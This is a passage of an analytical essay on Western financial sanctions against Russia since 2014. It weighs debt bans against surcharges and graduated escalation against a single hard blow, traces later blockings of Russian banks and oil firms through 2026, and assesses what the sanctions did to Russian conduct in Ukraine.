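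Nigmatulina accepts that lending shifted but doubts that the market was responsible, because the state dominates Russian banking and so the banks probably supported sanctioned firms directly. Keerati has some evidence against this. Sanctioned firms still shrank 20 to 24 percent less than others after Keerati controlled for strategic status, state ownership or political connections, and the gap was wider among firms without such ties. The central bank's emergency loans in 2014 were also spread widely, adding 3 to 8 percent to the assets of the three largest sanctioned banks and about 8 percent to those of other banks.

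These checks measure a firm's connections, not the help it received, so they would miss a state bank that lent to a private company because an official had asked it to. Rosneft's bond sale in December 2014 is consistent with both state protection and credit rationing. Banks could sensibly treat Rosneft as a safe borrower, partly because the central bank had agreed to lend against the bonds. The main difference between the two mechanisms is that taxpayers fund state protection, while credit rationing hurts smaller firms and their workers.

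### Whether protection is a cost to the government

Ahn and Ludema argue that protection can count as a success for the sanctions, because if the aim is to change a government's conduct, it is better for the government to bear the cost than for a company to do so. Ahn's slides quote a 1967 analogy by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which someone buys a bullet knowing that his adversary can stop it with a bulletproof vest. The buyer has wasted his money if the vest is cheap, but has done very well if it is expensive.

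Estimates of what it cost Russia to protect its strategic firms from the sanctions vary widely. In 2017, Ahn and Ludema put the cost of making up these firms' lost revenue at $13 billion or more. In 2022, Ahn put the cost of protection at $77 billion and the total cost of the sanctions at $173 billion, or 7.5 percent of Russia's 2013 GDP. That total is several times most other estimates of the damage to the economy. It is probably too high, because it adds up estimates that, as Ahn warns, capture the revenue sanctioned firms lost relative to their competitors. If a customer leaves a sanctioned supplier for another Russian one, the country as a whole loses little.

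The large public aid to banks is better evidence that protection cost the state money, although some of the aid went to banks that were not under sanctions, and banks would have needed some aid in the recession anyway.

A government may also be able to pass the cost of sanctions on to its citizens. Ahn (2021), in *The Real Russia 'Reset'*, writes that ordinary Russians suffered inflation, lower living standards and poorer public services. Meanwhile, the business elite came to depend more on the Kremlin, so sanctions meant to turn powerful people against Putin's policy may have tied them to him. Ahn proposes publicizing the bailouts so that Russians blame their government for the cost. That might work where voters can remove the government, but it is much harder where the state controls most of the television news.

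### A surcharge instead of a ban

Keerati also used the model to compare the debt ban with other measures. The simplest change would have been to name fewer companies. The sanctions covered about 34 percent of Russia's foreign borrowers, measured by assets. In the model, unlisted firms suffer more than the targets, on average, once the sanctions cover more than 12 percent. That limit rises to 41 percent in the long run, because Russian households save more and gradually replace the lost foreign money.

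Another option is a surcharge on foreign borrowing, which would let listed companies keep borrowing abroad at a higher price. With a surcharge of 1.7 percentage points, listed companies shrink by 6.4 percent and other firms by 10.2 percent. With a complete cutoff, listed companies shrink by 9.5 percent and other firms by 17.7 percent. Keerati's main simulation of the 2014 sanctions instead gives an immediate loss of 7 percent for listed companies and 27 percent for other firms, so the ranking of the options is more reliable than the exact numbers.

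The surcharge is only slightly better aimed than the cutoff. For every 1 percent that the listed companies shrink, other firms shrink by about 1.6 percent under the surcharge and 1.9 percent under the cutoff. Its main advantage is that the pressure lasts longer, since companies that can still borrow abroad have less reason to replace foreign lenders with Russian ones. A surcharge would also be easier to calibrate than a ban, because a government could raise or lower it by a fraction of a point. But it would have to stay low enough that foreign loans were no more expensive than Russian ones. Otherwise the listed companies would borrow at home, and the effect would be the same as a ban.

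In Keerati's model, the best way to concentrate the harm on the targets is to make them less productive, for instance by withholding parts or equipment they need. A 4.4 percent loss of productivity shrinks the targets by 6.5 percent and has almost no effect on other firms. In a 2019 version of their study, Ahn and Ludema likewise found that sanctioned firms lost more in industries that depended on Western services. The closest measures in 2014 were Directive 4 and the export controls on drilling equipment, but they applied mostly to future projects. Keerati's model leaves out government contracts and subsidies, so a real equipment ban would probably hurt the targets less than the simulation suggests.

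## Raising the pressure in steps

The sanctions tightened in a few large steps between March and December 2014, whereas a surcharge on foreign borrowing could have risen by a fraction of a percentage point at a time. The steps were partly deliberate, since staging was one of the five principles that Singh and other officials wrote down.

Graduated escalation means raising pressure in steps, each tied to the target's conduct, while holding stronger steps in reserve. A government that prefers a single large blow immediately uses the strongest measure it can accept. Delay can look like escalation because both start with something mild, but a government that is escalating has told the target which conduct will bring the next step and has that step ready.

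The West mostly delayed in the spring of 2014. Obama signed the order permitting sectoral sanctions on 20 March. *Latest US Sanctions Against Russia Target Financial Services and Energy Sector* (2014), a post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, mentions press reports from that spring that finance and energy would probably be next if the situation in Ukraine did not improve. But Fishman told ChinaTalk that American and European officials spent the following months negotiating the next step.

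### The sequence from March to December

| Date (2014) | Events in Ukraine | Threat | Measures imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–20 March | Russia seizes and annexes Crimea | Obama's order allows action against whole sectors | US freezes on officials, Bank Rossiya and Putin's associates |
| 28 April | Armed pro-Russian groups spread through Donetsk and Luhansk | Sanctions on finance and energy | US freezes on Igor Sechin, Sergei Chemezov and others |
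| 16 July | Russia sends weapons to the separatists | More companies and wider prohibitions | US 90-day debt limit on four companies; US blocks eight arms makers |
| 29–31 July | Separatists shoot down flight MH17 on 17 July | Rising costs if Russia continues | US adds three banks; EU adopts its own ban, covering five state banks |
| 12 September | Russian troops fight in the Donbas in August; ceasefire signed in Minsk on 5 September | "Ever-increasing sanctions" | US adds Sberbank, Rostec and two energy companies; both sides cut the banks' limit to 30 days and restrict future oil projects |
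| 18–19 December | Russia still holds Crimea | A new US law allows further sanctions | US bans nearly all trade with Crimea; EU bans investment there |

The United States imposed the first sectoral sanctions on 16 July, the day before MH17 was destroyed. Fishman says that Obama's team had lost patience with European delays and decided to act alone. According to Crowell & Moring, the EU also announced on 16 July that new sanctions might follow by the end of the month. American bank executives complained that business would move from the dollar to the euro and to their rivals in Frankfurt and London. Most of the people killed on MH17 were Europeans, the majority of them Dutch, and the crash made European governments willing to match the American measures and even go beyond them.

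The Treasury attached only loose conditions to these steps. On 16 July it warned that it might add energy companies and prohibitions "if the Russian government does not take steps to de-escalate," according to the U.S. Treasury's *Announcement of Treasury Sanctions on Entities Within the Financial Services and Energy* (2014). For the banks, it said only that it might do so "if we decide to." In September, the U.S. Treasury's *OFAC Announcement of Expanded Treasury Sanctions within the Russian Financial Services* (2014) promised more unless Russia "abandons its current path" and works toward a negotiated settlement. None of these warnings named a specific act or a deadline, so Moscow could not have known whether withdrawing its tanks but leaving its advisers in place would be enough.

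The timing in September also made the link between the sanctions and Russia's conduct less clear. The largest step came a week after Russia and Ukraine agreed to a ceasefire. Western governments were responding to the fighting in August and doubted that the ceasefire would hold, but Moscow could reasonably have concluded that signing it had no effect on the sanctions.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Ukraine-related Sanctions*, called the financial part of the September step "a relatively modest expansion" and the oil part a significant tightening. In December Obama signed a law authorizing further sanctions but said he did not intend to use it for the time being. Other measures that month isolated Crimea but left the limits on the large companies unchanged. The pressure on those companies stopped rising after 12 September, except that OFAC later listed more of their subsidiaries and, in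 2017, shortened some of the debt maturities it allowed.

### Three premises behind gradual pressure

The first premise is that a measure held in reserve can deter. If OFAC had blocked Rosneft in March, it would have had little left to threaten Rosneft with in August. But such a measure deters only if the target expects to face it for continuing and to avoid it by stopping, and vague conditions weaken both expectations.

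Slow action also weakens the threat of sanctions. Senator Bob Corker, the leading Republican on the Senate's foreign relations committee, welcomed the July sanctions but said that the delay had damaged American credibility, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Obama's latest sanctions against Russia include oil, gas firms*. Republicans had been calling for sanctions on these companies for months. Corker was a political opponent of the president, but his complaint has some force, because Moscow had four months between the order and the first listing to doubt that a listing would come.

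Supporters of raising pressure in steps also argue that smaller steps make it easier for allies to join. A government unsure what its economy can tolerate may agree to a small measure but reject a large one. The events of 2014 partly support this, since the American step of 16 July gave Europe a design to copy two weeks later. But EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, and several had been reluctant before the MH17 crash, so nobody can say how much of the design Europe would have copied without the crash.

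Allies can also halt escalation. When the ruble collapsed that winter, European leaders were alarmed at how much damage the sanctions seemed to be doing, since they were supposed to be precise. Fishman recalls François Hollande, the French president, saying that they did not want to push Russia to its knees. Fishman thinks this alarm partly explains the rush to sign a second Minsk agreement in February 2015. European support had made the pressure far stronger, but it also made the threat of stronger sanctions less credible, because Moscow could see that Europe did not want to impose them.

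The last premise is that officials learn from each step before taking the next. In 2014 they hardly had time, because they took the three main steps within about eight weeks and the debt ban worked slowly. A listed bank could put off its first repayments with 90-day loans, and Russian banks could still borrow a good deal abroad until the fourth quarter. The currency crisis came three months after the September step.

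In the eight weeks between steps, officials had time to find legal gaps, such as the EU's failure to cover bank loans, and to see that listing VTB had not caused a panic in Western markets, but they could not yet measure the damage to Russia. By the time they knew that the effect had exceeded their expectations, they had stopped tightening or easing the sanctions. Officials can learn from each step only if they wait for it to take effect before taking the next, and during a war they cannot always wait that long.

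### Whether threats moved markets more than sanctions did

Singh makes a stronger claim for holding measures back. He told the Senate in 2018 that signals of future sanctions were at least as potent as the sanctions themselves, and that "the best sanctions are never used." Obama gave such signals in March, July and September 2014, each time alongside new measures. According to Singh, many of the worst days in Russian markets followed these warnings rather than formal sanctions announcements. He explains that asset prices depend on what investors expect, so a threat can cause losses before anyone enforces it.

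Threatening a sanction could plausibly do more damage than later imposing it, but only if the threat leads investors to think the sanction is more likely than not. Suppose a Russian bank's shares trade at 100 and a sanction would reduce them to 60. If investors respond to a threat by putting the chance of the sanction at 25 percent, the price falls by 10. If the government then imposes the sanction, the price falls by another 30.

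A threat can also do more damage than the sanction itself if the sanction turns out milder than investors feared. If they see an even chance of the severe sanction, the price falls to 80. If the government then announces a narrower measure that lowers the price by only 15 from its original level, and rules out anything worse, the price rises to 85. Something like this may have happened in 2014, when Obama's order referred to whole sectors and OFAC then listed a few companies. It would fit Mamonov and Pestova's finding that Russian bond yields moved in the unexpected direction on the day of an announcement.

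Threats therefore work because investors expect action to follow, and they will stop working if a government keeps threatening without acting. Singh accepts this, and told the House that by 2019 investors regarded the American sanctions program on Russia as "political theater." Moody's raised Russia's credit rating to investment grade in February of that year, and in March the Russian government sold more dollar debt than at any time since 2013.

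Singh's evidence for 2014 is also thin. He doesn't list the days in question or say how far prices fell in either statement. Oil prices and news from the front were also moving Russian markets in those months. He was well placed to watch, but he was also defending a policy he had helped to design.

Singh did propose a way to use threats that did not depend on presidential speeches. The government could require Americans to disclose any holdings in Promsvyazbank, a bank that served Russia's defense industry, and perhaps in VEB. Investors would take this as a sign that a ban might follow, and many would sell. Singh called this "constructive ambiguity." It would be a very mild first step and easy to withdraw, but like any other threat, it would lose force if no ban ever came.

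The threat of sanctions can also alarm investors without deterring the government. President Biden warned publicly in late 2021 that an invasion of Ukraine would bring swift and severe sanctions, but Russia still invaded.

### The argument for striking hard at once

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study of sanctions since the First World War, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott gave the best-known advice against gradual pressure, which was to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength. They argued that slowly rising pressure gives a target time to find new suppliers, build new alliances and rally its public. In their view, imposing sanctions all at once denies the target that time and also shows that the government imposing them is willing to accept losses of its own.

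Fishman's verdict on 2014 is similar but more qualified. He faults Obama for being cautious that year and for deferring to Europe. But he thinks the more serious mistake came after the second Minsk agreement in February 2015, when the Obama administration decided only to maintain its existing sanctions. Russia interfered in the 2016 American election despite Obama's threat of drastic sanctions, and the measures that followed in December 2016 were minor. Meanwhile, European companies signed up to build Nord Stream 2, a pipeline that would double the amount of gas Russia could send directly to Germany. Fishman thinks it was logical for Putin to conclude that the penalties for annexing Crimea had been tolerable.

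This is an argument against stopping, but it is compatible with starting small. The American campaign against Iran's oil exports, which Fishman considers the most effective oil embargo in modern history, was gradual. Under a rule that took effect in 2012, foreign banks could keep paying Iran's central bank for oil as long as their country significantly reduced its purchases every six months. Iran's exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day to about 1 million in roughly a year. Buyers also had to hold their payments in local accounts that Iran could use only for trade with the buyer's country, and about $100 billion built up in these accounts within 18 months.

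Unlike the sanctions on Russia, the Iran rule had the steps written into it. Pressure rose every six months unless officials chose to stop it, whereas raising pressure on Russia required officials in Washington and Brussels to agree. An automatic schedule removes much of the delay and makes later steps more believable. But the Iran schedule did not closely follow Iran's behavior from one half-year to the next, so it lost some of the responsiveness that makes graduated escalation attractive. Iran's economy was also much smaller than Russia's, and its oil was easier to replace.

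Officials objected to a single large blow in March 2014 because a block on Russia's largest banks might have spread panic through Europe. The United States would probably also have acted alone, and Russian companies could then have borrowed in London and Frankfurt, as the American bankers feared. A realistic alternative would have been to impose the September version of the debt ban, with all six banks and the 30-day limit, as soon as Europe was ready to join in late July. That would have saved about six weeks.

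### What Russian banks did with the warning

If gradual sanctions let a target adapt, companies should show signs of preparing before OFAC listed them. Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena (2023), in *“Crime and Punishment”?*, looked for this in the monthly balance sheets of Russian banks. They identified 44 banks sanctioned between 2014 and 2019, in 12 announcements. Twenty, including the largest state banks, came under debt restrictions, and together they held half of the banking system's assets. The other 24, which held less than 2 percent, had their assets frozen.

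The first announcement was the freeze on Bank Rossiya in March 2014. Mamonov and colleagues treated it as a warning to other banks with state ties, and compared these banks with similar ones that had no known political connections and never came under sanctions. They could use only 36 of the 44 banks, mainly because some did not publish their accounts.

The banks that later came under the debt ban responded to the warning by borrowing more abroad. Over two years, anticipation of sanctions raised their foreign borrowing by 2.1 percent of total liabilities relative to other banks, or about 1 percent of Russia's GDP (roughly $20 billion before the ruble fell). They also reduced their foreign assets by 2.3 percent of total assets. After OFAC listed them, they cut their foreign borrowing by almost as much as they had raised it.

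Because old debt was exempt, a bank that expected to lose access to Western lenders had good reason to borrow long-term while it still could. Governments could reduce this incentive by announcing that any future ban will cover debt issued from the date of the threat. But Western lenders might then hold banned loans that were legal when they made them, which is the kind of harm the exemption prevented.

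Banks that expected a full asset freeze behaved differently. Those that OFAC later blocked reduced both their foreign borrowing and their foreign assets by 2.4 percent. The Russian National Commercial Bank, which operated in Crimea and was not yet under sanctions, cut its foreign assets from 17 percent of its total assets to 2 percent within two months of the freeze on Bank Rossiya. Bank Rossiya had less warning, and its foreign assets fell from 25 percent to 8 percent within a month of the freeze.

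Anticipation also hurt the banks. Private depositors saw that sanctions might be coming and withdrew money equal to about 2 percent of the future debt-sanctioned banks' liabilities before OFAC listed them. The government replaced the lost deposits. The banks then moved their lending away from companies, which might face sanctions too, and toward households. Corporate loans fell by 4.0 percent of GDP and household loans rose by 4.1 percent. As Singh argued, a threat does real harm when it leads depositors to withdraw their money and banks to stop lending, though much of the harm here fell on borrowers who had nothing to do with Ukraine.

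Mamonov and colleagues conclude that the damage to Russia could have been much larger if Western governments had not phased the sanctions in. The evidence that phasing reduced the damage is convincing, but the size of the reduction is less certain. VTB had only about four months between the first freeze and its listing, and Sberbank less than six. Keerati thought the interval too short for Russian firms to react much. The banks that had longer warning were mostly small subsidiaries, such as the seven sanctioned in December 2015. A falling ruble also raises the ruble value of foreign debt, most of all at banks that owe a lot, so the estimate depends on how closely the comparison banks resembled the sanctioned ones.

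Even at face value, the extra borrowing was about a sixth of the $120 billion that Russian companies reportedly had to refinance in 2015. It weakened the sanctions at first but did not come close to canceling them. Much of the warning came from the March freezes and the months of delay that followed, rather than from the gaps between the steps in July and September.

### Lower debts and larger reserves, 2015–2021

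The long pause after 2014 gave Russia far more room to adapt. The banks that would later face the debt ban owed 11 percent of their total liabilities abroad in January 2014, but only 4 percent by January 2019. Some of this drop was the intended effect of the sanctions. But a bank that has repaid its foreign loans no longer has to refinance them, so a stricter ban on new ones will do it little further harm.

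The same thing happened across the economy. Russia's foreign debt fell from more than $730 billion in July 2014 to less than $500 billion by the end of 2021. Its reserves were back to their pre-sanctions level by 2018, were approaching $500 billion when Singh testified in May 2019, and exceeded $600 billion by the end of 2021. Oil prices helped, as they had tripled from their low point by the time of his Senate testimony. Singh concluded that Russia could now withstand tougher sanctions, and in 2018 he recommended the ban on new Russian government debt that he had been wary of in 2014. In April 2021 the United States barred its financial institutions from buying such debt directly from the issuer.

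However, the 2014 sanctions led Russia to protect itself against a loss of foreign loans. It paid down debt and saved foreign currency, much of which it kept in Western countries. On 28 February 2022 the United States banned all dealings with Russia's central bank (OFAC, *Publication of Financial Services Sectoral Determination and Directives*, 2022), and its allies took similar action. Russia lost the use of about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves, and the savings it had built up in response to the earlier sanctions made this loss larger.

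Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's warning therefore applies most clearly when every step is of the same kind. Cutting the permitted maturity of new debt from 90 days to 30 and then to 14 presses on the same weakness each time, so the target can see where to strengthen itself. A sender that moves to a different weakness can still surprise the target years later. The 2014 pause took away much of the debt ban's power but less of the West's total power over Russia's finances.

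### From partial restriction to blocking

In February 2022 OFAC used the 2014 design once more before abandoning it. On 24 February, the day of the full-scale invasion, it announced a 14-day debt limit and a ban on new shares for 13 large Russian companies. Some, such as Sberbank and Gazprombank, already faced the same debt limit under the 2014 directive for banks, but a debt limit was new for others, including Gazprom and Russian Railways. The new restrictions took effect on 26 March.

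On the same day, OFAC tried an intermediate step against Sberbank and 25 of its subsidiaries. American banks had to close the group's correspondent accounts and reject its payments, but did not have to freeze its property. This was far harsher than the debt ban because it cut Sberbank off from dollar payments. It also took effect on 26 March, and OFAC replaced it with a full block 11 days later.

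| Company | First listed in 2014 | Blocked | What prompted the blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEB | 16 July | 22 February 2022 | Russia recognized the two separatist regions as states |
| VTB | 29 July | 24 February 2022 | Russia launched the full-scale invasion |
| Sberbank | 12 September | 6 April 2022 | Evidence emerged of killings of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv |
| Gazprombank | 16 July | 21 November 2024 | No single event; the US wanted to close a remaining channel for war payments |
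| Rosneft | 16 July | 22 October 2025 | The US judged that Russia was not serious about peace talks |

The first three moves followed particular Russian acts within days or weeks, much as graduated escalation requires, but the last two did not. Gazprombank kept its access to dollar payments for more than two and a half years of full-scale war, and Rosneft spent over 11 years on the partial list before OFAC blocked it.

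Economic harm outside Russia explains the order better than the gravity of Russia's conduct does. VEB lent mainly inside Russia, and Singh had noted in 2018 that it had relatively few international links. Gazprombank handled payments for the gas that Europe still bought, and Rosneft was one of the world's largest oil exporters. Western governments blocked these two only after Europe had reduced its purchases and the oil market could better withstand the risk. As in 2014, they chose steps whose economic effects they could bear at the time.

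The United States can increase pressure on a bank even after fully blocking it, as it did with VTB. It blocked VTB in February 2022, and in September 2026 the Treasury announced further sanctions on the bank for helping Iran evade sanctions (*Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*). The new measure makes it riskier for foreign banks to deal with VTB, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals*). The Treasury accused VTB of opening offices in Iran, setting up a system to settle payments in rials and roubles, and trying to move billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. Because this step had nothing to do with Russia's conduct in Ukraine, a change in that conduct would not be enough to reverse it.

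OFAC has kept the 2014 restrictions in place alongside the later ones. VTB's SDN list entry still described it as subject to Directive 1 after the September change, according to OFAC's update *Iran-related Designation; Issuance of Amended Venezuela-related General License and Frequently Asked Question* (2026). Sberbank was on both the SDN and SSI lists in January, according to *Russia-related Designation Update and Designation Removal* (2026). The debt limit adds almost nothing while a bank is blocked, but it would apply again if OFAC lifted only the block.

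OFAC put 11 companies under the debt directives in 2014. By the end of October 2025 it had blocked seven of them, including Rostec and Gazprom Neft, and VTB had absorbed an eighth, Bank of Moscow. OFAC had not blocked the other three, Novatek, Transneft and Russian Agricultural Bank, or Gazprom, which in 2014 was only under the directive on oil projects. A likely reason is that other countries depend on what these companies do. Novatek and Gazprom export gas, Transneft's pipelines carry oil from Kazakhstan as well as Russia, and Russian Agricultural Bank serves the grain trade.

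Even blocking has turned out to be partial when a company has a large business abroad. OFAC blocked the oil company Lukoil on the same day as Rosneft, but has repeatedly licensed exceptions. In October 2026 it extended one of these into 2027 (Euronews, *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil*, 2026). The license covers Lukoil's Bulgarian companies and about 2,000 filling stations outside Russia, some 200 of them in the United States (h.ua, *Мінфін США продовжив санкційні винятки для «Лукойлу» до 24 квітня 2027 року*, 2026). The stations may pay their staff, rent and suppliers, but may not send money to Russia. A month later OFAC extended permission for talks on the sale of Lukoil's foreign assets to 19 December (Kommersant, *Минфин США продлил разрешение на переговоры о продаже зарубежных активов ЛУКОЙЛа*, 2026). In 2014 OFAC avoided harm to outsiders by banning only a few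 kinds of dealing with a company, whereas with Lukoil it bans nearly all kinds and then licenses exceptions.

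## What the sanctions did to Russian conduct in Ukraine

The sanctions had helped push Russia into a currency crisis by the end of 2014, but their purpose was to change what Russia did in Ukraine. A government can use sanctions to reverse an act, to deter the next one, to show other countries the consequences of such an act, or to weaken the target so that it can do less harm. Critics of the 2014 sanctions tend to judge them by whether they reversed what Russia had done and point to Crimea, which Russia kept, while defenders tend to judge them by whether they deterred further action and point to Mariupol, a Ukrainian port that Russian-backed forces threatened in 2014 but that Russia did not take until 2022.

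### Reversal, signals and military capacity

The sanctions reversed very little of what Russia had done in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's *Evaluating Western Sanctions on Russia* (2016) argues that the first asset freezes would not have got Russian troops out of Crimea under any Russian leader. Drezner's *Lose-Lose* gives the general reason that leaders suffer more politically for retreating from a policy than for never starting it.

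The conditions for success were also poor. The Mercatus Center's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Instrument* cites a study of 116 earlier cases, which found that sanctions were most likely to change a target's behavior when the goal was modest, the target was smaller than the senders and on good terms with them, and the senders acted quickly at little cost to themselves. Russia's economy was smaller than those of the United States and the EU. But giving up Crimea was a large demand, relations with Washington were bad, and the senders took four months to impose the first sectoral sanctions.

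*The New Deterrent?* (Moret, Biersteker and colleagues, 2016) rated the sanctions at each stage on how well they coerced Russia, constrained it and sent a signal. Coercion rated lowest, though the paper credits the sectoral sanctions with a few concessions between July 2014 and March 2015, such as access to the MH17 crash site and the removal of some heavy weapons. Signalling rated highest, although it weakened after March 2015 as some European governments tired of the sanctions and sent trade delegations to Moscow. But a high rating for signalling means only that the West made its objection clear and accepted some cost to do so. Harrell hopes that Russia's losses will deter other countries from seizing territory, but he has no example of a government that changed its plans.

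The evidence that the sanctions weakened Russia's military capacity is also weak. In 2015 Harrell found that they had made it harder for Russia to buy some high-tech equipment but had not yet forced it to cut military spending. Moret and colleagues report that Russian arms production rose in 2014 and 2015 because of Indian and domestic orders. Drezner notes that in early 2022 the arms industry still depended on imported chips that Russia could not make, but this did not prevent a far larger war.

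That leaves deterrence, for which the sanctions' defenders cite three episodes.

### The May 2014 election

On 2 May 2014, Obama and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, warned Russia that it would face broader economic sanctions if it disrupted Ukraine's presidential election. The EU gave a similar warning on 12 May. Ukrainians voted on 25 May and elected Petro Poroshenko. Harrell finds that Russia generally let the election go ahead, except in areas that separatists controlled.

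The order of events here fits deterrence. The threat was also clearer than the Treasury's later warnings because it specified an act and a date, so Moscow knew what to avoid.

But the exception is large. A timeline by EUISS (2015), an EU research institute, shows that pro-Russian militias seized more territory that month and drove Ukrainian guards from the Russian border. On 11 May separatists held referendums on independence in parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. The threat did not slow the war, and although it may have protected the election, Russia may have had little ability to disrupt voting elsewhere anyway.

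### The September 2014 ceasefire

Neither the threat of sanctions nor the first sectoral sanctions stopped Russia from sending hundreds of tanks and other weapons into Ukraine in July and August. By mid-August Ukrainian forces had recaptured much of the separatists' territory. Russia then sent in regular troops, who joined the separatists in defeating a Ukrainian force at Ilovaisk at the end of the month. Russian troops fired on Ukrainian soldiers leaving through an agreed safe corridor and killed 360 of them, according to the Kyiv Independent. Other Russian-backed forces advanced along the coast toward Mariupol.

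On 5 September, representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), together with separatist leaders, signed the Minsk Protocol. Kyiv Post's *Minsk protocol published in Ukraine's official newspaper* lists twelve provisions, beginning with an immediate ceasefire, OSCE monitoring, and a law on temporary self-government for parts of Donetsk and Luhansk.

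The new sanctions took effect on 12 September, so they cannot have caused Russia to sign the protocol a week earlier. Harrell dates the ceasefire agreement to 19 September and suggests that the sanctions may have been one reason Russia supported parts of it. The document signed that day was a follow-up memorandum, which called for a demilitarized zone and the withdrawal of all foreign fighters, according to The Express Tribune's *Key points of new Ukraine peace protocol* (2014). The sanctions could have influenced the memorandum, but its stated purpose was to carry out the ceasefire the parties had already promised.

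The threat of further sanctions is a more plausible explanation for the pause in fighting than the sanctions themselves, since American and European officials had made new threats in August. But the military situation could also explain it. Ukraine had just lost badly and needed the fighting to stop. Russia had saved the separatist regions from collapse and obtained a promise of special status for them, so it had reason to pause even without the threats.

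### Mariupol, Debaltseve and the second Minsk agreement

Two analysts suggest that sanctions helped protect Mariupol, but at different times. Stanislav Secrieru, who wrote the chapter on Russian behavior in the EUISS report, argues that the September 2014 sanctions stopped an offensive against the city when it was almost defenseless. But the ceasefire came before the sanctions, so they could at most have discouraged Russia from resuming the attack. Harrell thinks the threat of broader sanctions may have helped deter an attack in February 2015. The timing fits this claim better, but by then Ukraine had had five months to strengthen its defenses. Russian-backed forces attacked the town of Marinka that June and failed, which Secrieru attributes to improvements in Ukraine's army.

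Russia held back only in some places that winter. Separatists captured the ruins of Donetsk airport on 21 January 2015 and, with Russian troops, attacked Debaltseve, a railway junction. Ukraine, Russia, Germany and France negotiated a second agreement, Minsk II, on 12 February. The EU added more people and organizations to its blacklist on 16 February, and Russian-led forces took Debaltseve two days later. Chatham House argues that Moscow used force during the talks to frighten Western negotiators into pressing Ukraine to give in.

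Minsk II called for a ceasefire, the withdrawal of heavy weapons, constitutional reform in Ukraine, and local elections in the separatist areas under Ukrainian law. Ukraine and Russia interpreted it in incompatible ways. *The Minsk Conundrum* (Allan, 2020) explains that Ukraine saw the Minsk agreements as a way to restore its sovereignty, starting with a ceasefire, a Russian withdrawal and the return of control over the border. Russia wanted the agreements to limit that sovereignty. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking the agreement by failing to take the next step.

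The Minsk II ceasefire did not hold. Fighting decreased in the spring of 2015, but OSCE monitors recorded more than 300,000 violations a year from 2016 to 2018. Five years after the signing, the parties had not fully carried out any of the agreement's 13 measures.

Moret and colleagues give the sanctions partial credit for keeping Russia behind the ceasefire line between July 2014 and March 2015. This seems generous, because Debaltseve fell during that period. They judge the sanctions more effective at constraining Russia after March 2015, when the front moved much less. But a stable front could also mean that Ukraine had become harder to attack, or that Russia had what it wanted for the time being.

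### Conduct just below the threshold

Harrell noticed that Russia seemed to escalate in cycles. It increased its intervention to just below the level it expected to trigger new sanctions, or to a level where it thought it could bear them. Then it eased off or opened new peace talks before the sanctions came.

An example shows why a graduated scheme encourages this. Suppose a government can send up to 12,000 soldiers into a neighboring country, and each thousand is worth $1 billion to it. Other countries announce a sanction that will cost it $6 billion if it sends more than 5,000, and a second that will cost it another $9 billion if it sends more than 10,000.

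| Soldiers sent | Gain | Cost of sanctions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $5 billion | None | $5 billion |
| 10,000 | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| 12,000 | $12 billion | $15 billion | –$3 billion |

The government does best by sending exactly 5,000. If the first sanction cost only $3 billion, it would do better to send 10,000 and accept the penalty, for a net gain of $7 billion. This is the other half of Harrell's observation, that the target crosses a line because it expects the sanctions to be manageable.

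The scheme still reduces the number of soldiers sent, because without it the government would send all 12,000. A single large sanction above 10,000 soldiers would do less, since the government could then send 10,000 without penalty. Setting the first trigger low reduces the number of violations that go unpunished, though any trigger above zero allows some.

Scaling back a violation helps the violator when it can keep what it gained. If the 5,000 soldiers capture a town and half of them then go home, their side keeps the town while the number of soldiers falls well below the limit. The government can do the same with the next town. To prevent this, the other countries would have to penalize what the government has gained so far, not just the number of soldiers present.

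The sanctioning governments could also charge Russia $1.2 billion for every thousand soldiers it sends, starting with the first thousand. Russia would then lose money on each thousand and send none. But the governments would have to count soldiers Russia is trying to hide, and agree to punish even a small violation. *Michael McFaul's testimony to Congress on Russian sanctions* (2018) proposed something similar. McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, wanted Congress to treat every day of Russian support for the war as a new violation and to set a timetable in law for raising the sanctions. He also wanted laws that spelled out in advance the penalty for each possible Russian act.

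Shagina (2022), in *Sanctions against Russia*, proposes keeping the thresholds private, telling the target only the consequences, and sometimes imposing sanctions before it crosses a line. A target that doesn't know where the line is cannot safely go right up to it. But it can learn roughly where the line is by seeing what goes unpunished, and Russia had many chances to do so between 2014 and 2021. Secrecy would also give up the main advantage of the May 2014 threat, which was that Moscow knew exactly what to avoid.

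Some of Russia's conduct fits Harrell's pattern. When the separatists held their own elections in November 2014, Moscow said it "respected" the results but did not formally recognize them. Secrieru credits the threat of new sanctions for this. Taking Debaltseve brought no new restrictions on Russia's large companies, so Moscow was right if it judged that the consequences of the attack would be tolerable.

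The attack on Marinka fits less well. Secrieru suggests that the EU's debate in the spring of 2015 over extending the sanctions helped prevent a major offensive, but the attack came in early June, less than three weeks before the EU extended them. That was a bad time for a government trying to divide Europe. Armies also pause to rest and resupply, and from outside such a pause would look much like a response to the threat of sanctions. Harrell himself says only that Russia "appears" to follow this strategy.

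### Whether Russia would have gone further

Officials who worked on the sanctions often defend them by arguing that Russia might otherwise have gone further. According to the Atlantic Council, Victoria Nuland, then the State Department's senior official for Europe, told the Senate that American readiness to toughen sanctions had probably helped deter further land grabs. Singh told the House in 2019 that observers had argued convincingly that, without the economic costs of late 2014, Russia might have annexed more territory or marched to Kyiv, though he added that nobody could ever prove it.

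Singh cites McFaul's testimony, but McFaul is more cautious and discusses a different time. He says that Putin seemed ready in the spring of 2014 to annex a larger region called Novorossiya. He mainly credits Ukrainian soldiers with preventing this, and says that sanctions "may also have helped." At that point the West had only frozen some assets and threatened to do more, so this episode is not evidence about the debt ban or the costs of late 2014.

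Chatham House attributes the failure of Novorossiya to Ukrainian opposition, without citing sanctions as a cause. Few Ukrainians sided with Russia, and many fought back, probably killing several hundred Russian troops and irregular fighters. Russia would have faced this resistance with or without Western sanctions on its banks.

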